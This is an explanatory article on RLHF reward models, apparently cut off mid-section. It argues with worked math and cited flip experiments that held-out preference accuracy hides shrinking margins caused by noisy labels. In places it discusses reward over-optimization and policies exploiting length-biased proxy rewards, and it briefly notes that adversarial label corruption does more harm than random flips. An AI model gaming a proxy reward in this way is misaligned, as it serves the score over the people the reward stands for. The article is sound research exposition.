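# Why held-out preference accuracy can miss serious reward model degradation

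## Reward models and how they are checked

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for better responses. Developers use these numbers to pick among a language model's responses and to train the language model, mostly for qualities such as helpfulness that nobody can write as a formula. To train a reward model, they show people (or another AI system) two responses to the same prompt, record which one is preferred, and fit the network to thousands of such choices. The whole procedure, including training the language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

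Developers usually check a reward model by setting aside some of the recorded choices and measuring the share in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. This share, called held-out preference accuracy, can barely change while the scores become much less useful for choosing responses and training models, especially when some of the recorded choices are wrong.

### From preference pairs to a trained language model

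The data for a reward model consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and names this Rayleigh scattering. The other attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the Rayleigh answer, and that choice is one data point.

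*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known instance of the full pipeline, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers that were used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yielded many preference pairs (nine responses make 36). To make the reward model, the researchers removed the last layer of the fine-tuned language model, had it output a single score instead of text, and trained it on those pairs.

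In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. Leaving out an extra term that some of their runs included, the policy maximizes the average of

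r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first one, and the policy doesn't change. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

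Both methods push toward a high score from the reward model, which is a stand-in for the standard that matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls the reward model the proxy and the standard behind it the gold reward. In practice the gold reward is human judgment, which is expensive to collect in bulk, so the experiments used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The researchers used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on these labels. The 6-billion-parameter model then graded the responses produced by optimizing against those proxies. This let the researchers measure over-optimization, the point past which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

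### The Bradley–Terry model

Preference labels are comparisons, yet a reward model has to score one response at a time. What connects the two is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a judge picks A. A difference of 2 in A's favor gives 88%, and a difference of 0.1 gives 52.5%. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A.

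Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss in a few lines: write down the probability of each recorded choice, take the logarithm, average over the data, and flip the sign so that smaller is better. For a pair with preferred response w and losing response l, this gives

loss = −log σ( r(w) − r(l) )

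A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the winner leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The slope of the loss is steepest for pairs in the wrong order and flattens as the winner's lead grows, so training updates come mostly from pairs that the current scores get wrong or barely get right.

These formulas use only differences between scores, so the absolute level of a score carries no information. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that any reward function can be shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt without changing the preference probabilities or the best policy under the penalized objective above. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show which response is better. Researchers fix the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors'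 own answers averaged zero, and Gao and colleagues did the same for the initial policy's responses.

### Accuracy, margin and the case for a cheap test

The reward margin of a preference pair is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score, r(w) − r(l). Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs outside the training data whose margin is positive. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the margins nor the accuracy. Multiplying all scores by a positive number scales the margins by that number but does not change the accuracy.

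Reward model accuracy on human labels tends to look low. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models matched the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training data. But the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which left little room for higher accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement among annotators caps accuracy on older public test sets at somewhere between 60 and 70%. Guessing gets 50%, so only 10 to 20 points separate a useless reward model from an excellent one on such a test, and a drop of two or three points matters more than it seems.

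According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), the real question is whether a reward model leads to a good language model after training. Answering it directly means training and evaluating a new policy for every candidate reward model, which the paper calls "prohibitively expensive". The result would also be hard to interpret because, as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) points out, a bad policy may come from a bad reward model or from a problem during optimization. Held-out accuracy avoids both problems. It requires only one score per response and preference labels that the developer has already paid for. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason why accuracy is still the primary metric, even though Wen and colleagues had found that reward models of similar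 accuracy can produce quite different policies.

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024, and it became the most widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each paired with one better and one worse response. A reward model gets a point whenever it scores the better response higher, so random guessing scores about 50%.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), goes slightly beyond ordering. It mostly asks reward models to pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. One subset, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The score on Ties also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. The other five subsets, which contain most of the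 prompts, still count only which response scores highest.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Held-out preference accuracy doesn't measure the margin between the scores a reward model gives the two responses in a pair. Suppose two reward models score the same ten held-out pairs, and both rank the same eight correctly and the same two incorrectly. Both have 80% accuracy, even if one has wide margins and the other has narrow ones.

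| | Wide-margin model | Narrow-margin model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the eight correct pairs | +2 | +0.1 |
| Margin on the two wrong pairs | −2 | −0.1 |
| Held-out accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted chance that the higher-scored response wins | 88% | 52.5% |
| Average loss (guessing: 0.69) | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Accuracy cannot separate the two. The average loss can: by that measure the narrow-margin model is barely better than a coin.

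The narrow-margin model is not necessarily worse. If its scores are exactly the other model's scores divided by 20 on every response, best-of-N picks the same winner with either model. Reinforcement learning treats the two models differently when the penalty weight β is the same for both. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the penalized objective multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by e^(margin/β). With β = 1, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by 7.4, and a margin of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.1. But a developer who also divides β by 20 gets the same policy back. Because shrinking all the scores uniformly only changes their units, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, normalize rewards before comparing how widely each reward model spreads a policy's responses, which affects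 how fast reinforcement learning makes progress.

A reward model ranks responses less reliably when the margins between their scores shrink but its errors do not. Suppose that on new responses every difference in score carries a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error would reverse the order of two responses about 3 times in 100,000 if their underlying margin were 2, but 42 times in 100 if it were 0.1. Reliability therefore depends on the size of the margins relative to the errors, and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs measures neither.

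### What counts as degradation

A reward model has degraded when its scores have become less useful for choosing better responses or for training a policy to produce them. This definition is based on practical use, not on how many mistakes the model makes.

Shang and colleagues worked out which errors in a proxy reward hold back training by policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never produces has next to no effect. An error can even help. If the policy is much more likely to produce a mediocre response than the best one, training can get stuck around the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time, and scoring that response too low steers the policy past it. The proofs establish that two reward models with the same number of errors can differ greatly in usefulness, but they cover only a simplified policy with a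 single prompt and exact gradients, so they don't show how common helpful errors are in real training runs.

A reward model's scores can become less useful in three ways. The gap between the scores of good and bad responses can shrink, the few responses that decide the outcome can be ranked in the wrong order, or the scores can come to depend on features unrelated to quality.

A reward model with weaker separation can still rank most test pairs correctly, but by narrow margins. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) produced this effect in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by swapping the winner and loser in part of the training data. Accuracy held up fairly well, while the predicted probabilities bunched around 50%.

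Fewer errors can do more damage if they change which response the reward model ranks highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 16 responses to one prompt perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets only 15 of the 120 possible pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 87.5%, but best-of-16 sampling returns the worst response.

Test pairs can also be easier to judge than the responses a policy generates in training, which all come from one model and are often close in quality. In RewardBench, 100 of the chat pairs set GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and another 28 set responses with the top rating of 10 against responses rated 1. Frick and colleagues built their test to be closer to training, with 32 responses per prompt from the same language model and automatic checks of which were correct. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, led RewardBench in 2024 with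 a score of 89.0, but it distinguished correct from incorrect responses in only 61% of Frick and colleagues' pairs. The two tests also use different prompts, so closeness in quality does not explain the whole gap.

Reliance on irrelevant features is harder to notice because it can produce good held-out accuracy. Length is the familiar example. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between response length and reward. Suppose annotators picked the longer response in 70% of pairs, in both the training data and the held-out data. A reward model that measured only length would reach 70% accuracy, level with the InstructGPT reward models on unseen labelers, and a policy trained on it would learn to write needlessly long responses. To catch this kind of fault, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, had the same strong language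 model write both responses in a pair, then added versions of each in altered styles to measure how much style alone changes the scores.

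## Why random label errors shrink margins but spare accuracy

When Shen and colleagues swapped winners and losers at random, accuracy held up while the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. A short calculation explains both effects and gives the size of the shrinkage, assuming unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn the right probability for every pair. Real training meets neither condition, so random label errors can also harm the ranking.

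### What a flip does to one preference

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and let P be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A. Now suppose that random errors reverse each recorded label with probability ε, whatever the pair. A label in favor of A can come about in two ways: the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or the annotator preferred B and an error reversed it. The probability of a label for A is therefore

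P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

P′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2)

Flips multiply every probability's distance from 1/2 by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. The factor is positive when ε is below 1/2, so P′ lies on the same side of 1/2 as P. At ε = 0.3, a 90% preference for A becomes 66% and a 60% preference becomes 54%, so A still gets more labels than B in both cases.

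A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns P′. For a pair with margin m, the average loss over many labels is −P′ log σ(m) − (1 − P′) log(1 − σ(m)). Its slope is σ(m) − P′, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = P′. There, m equals log(P′/(1 − P′)), the log-odds of the labels after flipping, which has the same sign as the clean margin. A model that reached this minimum on every pair would be exactly as accurate on cleanly labeled test pairs as if it had been trained on clean labels.

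Its margins would be much smaller, though, as these values for ε = 0.3 show.

| Clean preference P | Clean log-odds | Flipped preference P′ | Learned log-odds | Share of log-odds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.696 | 0.83 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.6996 | 0.85 | 12% |

Strong preferences lose proportionally more of their margin because label errors cap the learned log-odds. Even if every annotator prefers A, a fraction ε of the labels will be B, so P′ cannot exceed 1 − ε and the learned log-odds cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). This limit is 2.20 at ε = 0.1, 0.85 at ε = 0.3 and 0.41 at ε = 0.4.

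This compression is uneven, so no single multiplier undoes it. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the difference in margin between a 90% preference and a 99.9% one from 4.7 points to 0.18. Multiplying the learned margins by 2.5 would restore the near-ties, but it would give the 99.9% pair a margin of 2.1 instead of 6.9.

Someone who knows ε can invert the formula: P = (P′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.3, this multiplies any error in P′ by 2.5, which matters most when P′ is near its maximum of 0.70. An estimate of P′ = 0.66 gives P = 0.90, but an estimate of 0.70 gives P = 1 and an infinite margin. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, proved that the flip rate cannot exceed the probability of a label in the noisy data. If the losing response gets 30% of the labels even on the most lopsided pairs, then ε is at most 0.3. It may be lower, since honest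 disagreement among annotators also contributes to that 30%.

### One score per response no longer fits

So far each pair has had its own margin. A real reward model gives each response a single score, so the margin between A and C must equal the A–B margin plus the B–C margin. Labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model satisfy this constraint exactly, but flipping some of them at random breaks it.

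Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each. The clean log-odds are 2.20 for each step and 4.39 for A against C, which is a preference of 98.8%. At ε = 0.3, the log-odds for each step shrink to 0.66, for a sum of 1.33, but the log-odds for comparing A with C directly are only 0.82. The sum also exceeds 0.85, the ceiling for any direct comparison at this ε.

The fitted scores depend on which pairs the annotators compared. If they compared all three pairs equally often, the best fit is a compromise, with gaps of 0.50 per step and 1.01 between A and C. If they never compared A with C, the model learns gaps of 0.66 per step and 1.33 between A and C. Both sets of scores put A, B and C in the right order.

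Uneven comparisons can also produce a wrong order, even with unlimited data. Suppose, as a constructed example, that a fourth response, D, is slightly better than A, with a clean margin over C of 5 against A's 4.39. Annotators compare D only with C, and A only with B. Flips cut D's lead over C to 0.83, while A's lead over C, which adds its lead over B to B's lead over C, is 1.33. The reward model therefore scores A half a point above D. It still correctly ranks every pair that the annotators compared, so accuracy on test pairs of the same kinds would not reveal the error. Such reversals may be rare in practice, because a real network shares what it learns across thousands of responses.

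Random label flips cannot change the ranking if annotators compare every response with every other equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their share of wins, and flips at rate ε turn a share w into (1 − 2ε)w + ε, which keeps the order. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same ranking in a proof about noisy preferences. In the proof, annotators compare every pair in a set once, and the response with the most wins is chosen. As the set grows, the expected gap between that response's true reward and the highest true reward in the set shrinks to zero.

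Preference datasets, by contrast, typically compare each response only once, so a thousand responses come with 500 comparisons, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The network has to infer the margins between all other pairs from features that responses share.

### The theory of learning from noisy labels

The idea that random errors leave the best answer unchanged is much older than reward models. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied how to learn a yes-or-no rule when random errors flip each label with a fixed probability ε below 1/2. A rule that is wrong on a share d of cases differs from a share ε + d(1 − 2ε) of the noisy labels. This share is smallest for the correct rule, where it equals ε, so a learner can still find that rule by choosing the one with the fewest mismatches.

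However, label errors shrink the correct rule's lead. At ε = 0.3, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 34%, so the lead is four points instead of the ten it would be on clean data. The number of examples that Angluin and Laird showed to be sufficient grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². They also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, even for very simple kinds of rules.

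In practice, training minimizes a smooth loss rather than the number of disagreements with the labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) gave guarantees for such losses, even when the two labels have different flip rates. With unequal rates, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best classifier for the clean labels only in its threshold.

In preference data, unequal error rates could come from annotators' bias toward the response they see first. Suppose they mislabel 10% of pairs when the first response is better and 40% when the second is. The first response will then be labeled better most of the time whenever its true chance of being preferred is above 20%. If the developer shuffles the order, the errors average out to random flips at a 25% rate, which preserve the ranking. If one model's responses always come first, they will often be labeled better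 than responses that people actually prefer.

Natarajan and colleagues also showed how to correct the loss when the flip rates are known. For the Bradley–Terry loss with a single flip rate, the corrected version for a pair with margin m is

[ (1 − ε) · loss(m) − ε · loss(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where loss(m) = −log σ(m). Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels, so with unlimited data it restores the full margins. The price is a noisier estimate, with an error bound that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε).

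In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved that the best classifier stays the same even if the flip rate varies between examples, as long as it is below 1/2 for every example. A classifier's excess error over the best one on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on noisy labels, where ρ is the highest flip rate of any example. That factor is 2.5 when ρ is 0.3 and 50 when ρ is 0.49.

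Menon and colleagues also proved that 1/2 is the only threshold these flips leave unchanged. This explains why accuracy is so well protected, since it depends only on the sign of each margin, which corresponds to that threshold. Other thresholds shift with the flip rate, so a developer who wants the pairs on which at least 80% of annotators agree needs to know the rate to choose the right cutoff. The cutoff would be 74% at a flip rate of 0.1 and 62% at 0.3.

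Sun and colleagues applied this idea to reward models and called it order consistency. They argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict preference probabilities accurately, because any scores that rank responses correctly lead to the same best response. This holds for best-of-N sampling, but less clearly for reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty.

Their theorem is also narrower than the general idea. It shows that a model that agrees with nearly all the noisy labels will also order most pairs correctly, provided that annotators are never worse than chance and become more reliable as the gap in quality widens. But the theorem requires agreement above 85%, and with 30% random flips no model can agree with more than 70% of fresh labels. The theorem therefore does not apply at that level of corruption, and the argument for robustness depends on the older results.

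### With limited data, hard pairs lose their order first

A finite dataset gives only an estimate of P′. Near a tie, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.5/√n for n labels, with or without flips. Flips multiply the probability's distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2ε, so keeping the same confidence about which response is better takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That multiple is 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 6.25 at ε = 0.3 and 100 at ε = 0.45.

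For a 60% preference, a majority vote needs about 65 clean labels to be right 95% of the time. If 30% of the labels are flipped, it needs about 420. For a 90% preference, the number rises by a similar multiple, from 3 to about 25, but the total is still far smaller.

Nobody collects 420 labels for one pair of responses, but a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs, so we can treat each kind of pair as having a fixed amount of evidence. With the equivalent of 101 labels per kind, the majority label orders pairs with a 90% preference correctly more than 99.9% of the time, even at ε = 0.3. For pairs with a 60% preference, the chance of the right order drops from 98% without label errors to 79% at ε = 0.3. If these hard pairs make up a fifth of a test set and the rest are clear-cut, the share of all pairs in the right order falls by only about four points, even though about one in five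 hard pairs is now in the wrong order.

Aouad and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect. They generated preference labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, once without noise and once by sampling from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Flips were most likely on pairs with similar gold rewards, so the noise was not uniform. The gold reward reached by optimizing against the trained models still grew with the amount of data almost as predicted, but the fit was somewhat looser. They suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

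### Memorized labels do not average out

The ideal result treats the loss as an average over many labels for each pair, but most training pairs have just one label. For a single label, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin grows. A network with enough capacity can therefore keep increasing the margin on every training pair, including those with wrong labels. The ceiling of 0.85 then no longer applies to the training pairs, and the network assigns wrong labels as high a probability as right ones.

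How much label errors reduce accuracy on new pairs depends on how much the model still averages over training labels. If all annotators would agree on every pair but 30% of the training labels are flipped at random, a predictor that copies the label of the most similar training pair is wrong on 30% of new pairs. A majority vote over the five most similar pairs is wrong on 16%, and a vote over 25 pairs is wrong on less than 2%.

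Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that ordinary training inevitably makes a reward model memorize errors. They split the expected loss into a part from correct labels, weighted by 1 − ρ, and a part from wrong labels, weighted by ρ, where ρ is the error rate for the given input. This split alone doesn't prove that the model will memorize errors. For a two-way preference with ρ below 1/2, the expected loss is the same mixture as in the flip formula, and it is lowest at a smaller margin with the correct sign. Memorization also requires a network that fits individual labels.

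The length of training therefore matters. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that deep networks learn general patterns first and fit the noisy examples later. Stopping early, or going through the data only once as Aouad and colleagues did, gives the model less opportunity to memorize those noisy examples.

### When the argument fails

Even when the average flip rate is low, a learner can choose the wrong rule if the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair. Angluin and Laird gave an example with two kinds of cases. The rarer kind makes up 10% of the data and has a flip rate of 0.6. The other 90% has a flip rate of 0.48, so the average is 0.492. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that gets all the rarer cases wrong and all the others right disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner with unlimited data will choose the wrong rule.

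The same can happen at a much lower average error rate. If annotators cannot check computer code and pick the more confident-sounding of two programs, they might choose the worse one in 60% of coding pairs. A flexible reward model will then learn to prefer the worse program, even if the labels elsewhere are clean. If coding pairs are 5% of a test set, this lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points.

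Xu and colleagues simulated concentrated errors of this sort. They computed a flip score for each pair from features such as response length and reversed the label of every pair whose score passed a cutoff, so all the labels in the affected group were wrong. With 30% of labels reversed, a small language model trained directly on the preferences ordered 55% of clean test pairs correctly, down from 68%.

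Label flips that depend on content can do harm even when the flip rate is below 1/2 everywhere. Suppose annotators prefer A to C with probability 0.9, on a topic where the flip rate is 0.4, and B to C with probability 0.6, on a topic where it is 0.05. After the flips, 58% of labels favor A over C and 59% favor B over C, so the majority is still right in both comparisons. But if nobody has compared A with B directly, a reward model fitted to these labels scores B above A, although the annotators' original preferences imply the opposite order.

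Errors that cluster on hard pairs are less harmful. Menon and colleagues proved that if errors are equally likely in both directions and become more likely as a preference gets closer to a tie, the noisy label probabilities stay on the same side of 1/2 and in the same order, so a pair with a stronger clean preference still has a stronger noisy one. Human errors probably follow this pattern to a large extent, since close calls are harder.

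Deliberate label flips can do much more damage than random ones. *Learning From Noisy Examples* and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrast the two cases. With random flips at any rate safely below 1/2, many learning algorithms can still reach arbitrarily high accuracy. When an adversary picks which examples to corrupt, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate much below the share of corrupted examples.

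The guarantee also requires a flexible enough model. According to *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), even mild random label flips can reduce low-capacity models, typically linear ones, to near random guessing. A reward model built as a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model is similarly limited, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

As ε approaches 1/2, the argument remains formally true but loses its practical value. Menon and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping some of the training labels, more often for digits that were easy to confuse. The model classified 94.5% of clean test images correctly when 30% of the labels were flipped, but only 68.7% when about 45% were.

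Some public preference data may be in this range. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of preferences over Reddit posts. A flagged label is not necessarily wrong, since such a tool can also flag honest disagreement on close pairs. But if 48% of labels were random flips, near-ties would need about 500 times as many labels as they do in clean data.

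## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

Researchers can measure how much harm wrong labels do by reversing a known share of the training labels, training a reward model on the result, and testing it on held-out pairs that keep their original labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol, which picks the pairs to reverse uniformly at random, so a clear-cut pair is as likely to get a wrong label as a near-tie. In theory, these flips should shrink margins but leave accuracy intact. Real reward models come close to this at low flip rates but fall short of it as the rate rises.

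### Thirty percent flips on four datasets

Shen and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2024. They used four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF, and votes from LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. On each dataset, they trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows what share of its best held-out accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of its training labels were wrong.

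| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Fourteen of the sixteen models kept at least 88%, and Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant". But a percentage of peak accuracy flatters the result, because guessing already gets 50%. A model that falls from 70% to 66.5% keeps 95% of its accuracy. It had gained only 20 points over chance, though, and it has lost 3.5 of them, or 17.5%. In general, a model with peak accuracy a that keeps a share f of it retains

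(f·a − 0.5) / (a − 0.5)

of its gain over chance. The result depends heavily on the peak.

| Share of peak accuracy kept | Gain kept if the peak was 60% | If it was 70% | If it was 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 87% |
| 90% | 40% | 65% | 73% |
| 85% | 10% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 78.9% | none | 26% | 44% |

Measuring accuracy as a share of its peak understates losses most for weak models. A model that peaked at 60% would still keep 83% of its accuracy if it lost everything it had learned and fell to chance. The 350-million-parameter model kept 88.6% on HH-RLHF, but its loss could be nearly as severe as that of Llama 2, which kept 78.9%. If their peaks were 60% and 70%, the smaller model would have kept about a third of its gain over chance and Llama 2 about a quarter.

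Meta had already used part of HH-RLHF to train the chat version of Llama 2, which probably explains the gap between the chat and plain versions on that dataset. The chat version started with some of the information that the flips were supposed to remove. The plain version kept the smallest share of its accuracy on three of the four datasets, which gives reason to doubt that larger reward models are automatically more robust.

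On RewardBench, scores for ordinary chat and safety barely moved until 40% of the labels were wrong. Scores for harder chat and reasoning questions provide little evidence about the effect of wrong labels, because most of these reward models did poorly on them even with clean labels. The stability is therefore best established on easy pairs, where we would expect it from theory.

As the flip rate rose, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50% sooner with HH-RLHF and LMSYS than with the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with. The paired responses in HH-RLHF are also more alike than those in UltraFeedback, judging by their text embeddings, and that alone could make the predictions less confident.

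### From clean labels to coin flips

An experiment from March 2026 measured the decline in more detail, using 56 reward models trained on all 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs and tested on the same 8,552 held-out pairs. Some started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and others from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. The random flip rates were 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50%, the last of which leaves no information in the labels about which response is better. Each rate had five training runs for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

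Accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%, when it was still above 61%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points to about chance, so 17.4 points is roughly all the accuracy the models had gained from training on the original labels. Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels removed 5%, 14% and 26% of that gain.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many pairs changed order. The ranking change rate is the share of test pairs that a corrupted model orders differently from the clean one. Some of these changes turn right answers into wrong ones and others do the opposite, so the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two counts. Combining the published accuracy and ranking change rates gives the approximate number of changes in each direction.

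| | 10% flips | 30% flips | 50% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking change rate | 11.3% | 20.4% | 43.7% |
| Pairs that went from right to wrong | 6% | 12% | 31% |
| Pairs that went from wrong to right | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Net drop in accuracy, in points | 0.9 | 4.5 | 17.4 |

With 10% of the preference labels flipped, about one test pair in nine changed order, but accuracy moved by less than a percentage point. The flips didn't cause all of that reordering, since two models trained on unflipped labels with different random seeds also disagree on close pairs. Accuracy here measures agreement with the HH-RLHF labels, which may themselves be wrong.

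The mean margin fell much faster than accuracy. The ED50, or halving dose, is a measure borrowed from pharmacology. Here it is the flip rate at which the mean margin on held-out pairs drops to half its clean value, and it was 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Both figures come from an S-shaped curve fitted to the results at five flip rates. No flip rate between 30% and 50% was tested, so Gemma's figure depends partly on the shape of that curve.

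Under the flip formula, an ideal reward model with unlimited data loses half its margin on a pair with a clean preference of 90% at a flip rate of about 19%. For near-ties, the margin halves at 25%, the highest rate for any pair. DeBERTa roughly matches these rates. Gemma kept more of its margin than the formula allows, possibly because one pass over the data was too short for the clean model's margins to reach their full size. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemma's advantage comes from its size, architecture or training settings, which all differed from DeBERTa's. The paper suggests that still larger models might tolerate more corruption, but the results for Llama 2 in Shen and colleagues' table suggest the opposite.

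The models mostly lost confidence. With clean labels, they made correct predictions with high confidence on 39% of the test pairs, but with 50% of labels flipped, they made practically none. Wrong predictions with high confidence did not become more common, so the models were not learning the reverse of the true preferences.

The models trained on flipped labels did rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 for the clean model, 0.22 at both 10% and 20% flips, and 0.29 at 30%. Even at 30%, length accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores. At 50%, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.15, but the rank (Spearman) correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, reached its highest value, 0.39. Outliers or a curved relationship are likelier causes of the low Pearson value than the paper's explanation, that scores were squeezed toward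 zero, because dividing every score by the same number leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. The rank correlation is more informative here. Labels flipped at 50% are random and favor neither long nor short responses, so the preference for length must have come from the network or the training process.

The experiment did not start with clean labels either. The paper reports that researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and infers that 10 to 15% of the original labels were already wrong. The simplest model of disagreement, in which both sides make independent mistakes at the same rate, gives a higher error rate of about 24%. Adding 10% random flips would then make about 30% of the labels wrong. The estimate would be lower if some disagreements reflect honest differences in taste, but either way the experiment added its flips to an unknown amount of existing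 noise.

The paper's main claim is that the reward signal can halve while accuracy remains "virtually unchanged". That description is fair when 10% of labels are flipped. At 16.3%, where DeBERTa's reward signal halves, accuracy drops by about two points, or a ninth of its gain over chance, which is small but not negligible. The description no longer fits at 30%, where accuracy loses a quarter of that gain.

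The drop in accuracy is easy to detect by comparison with a clean model, but a developer who has only the corrupted labels could still miss it. An accuracy of 61% on HH-RLHF could just as well come from a weak base model or from annotators who disagree.

### Flipping the hardest or the easiest pairs

Random flips imitate human error poorly. Pan and colleagues point out that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement, so wrong labels tend to cluster in particular kinds of pairs. Two further conditions in the HH-RLHF experiment targeted pairs by difficulty, flipping every label in either the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest.

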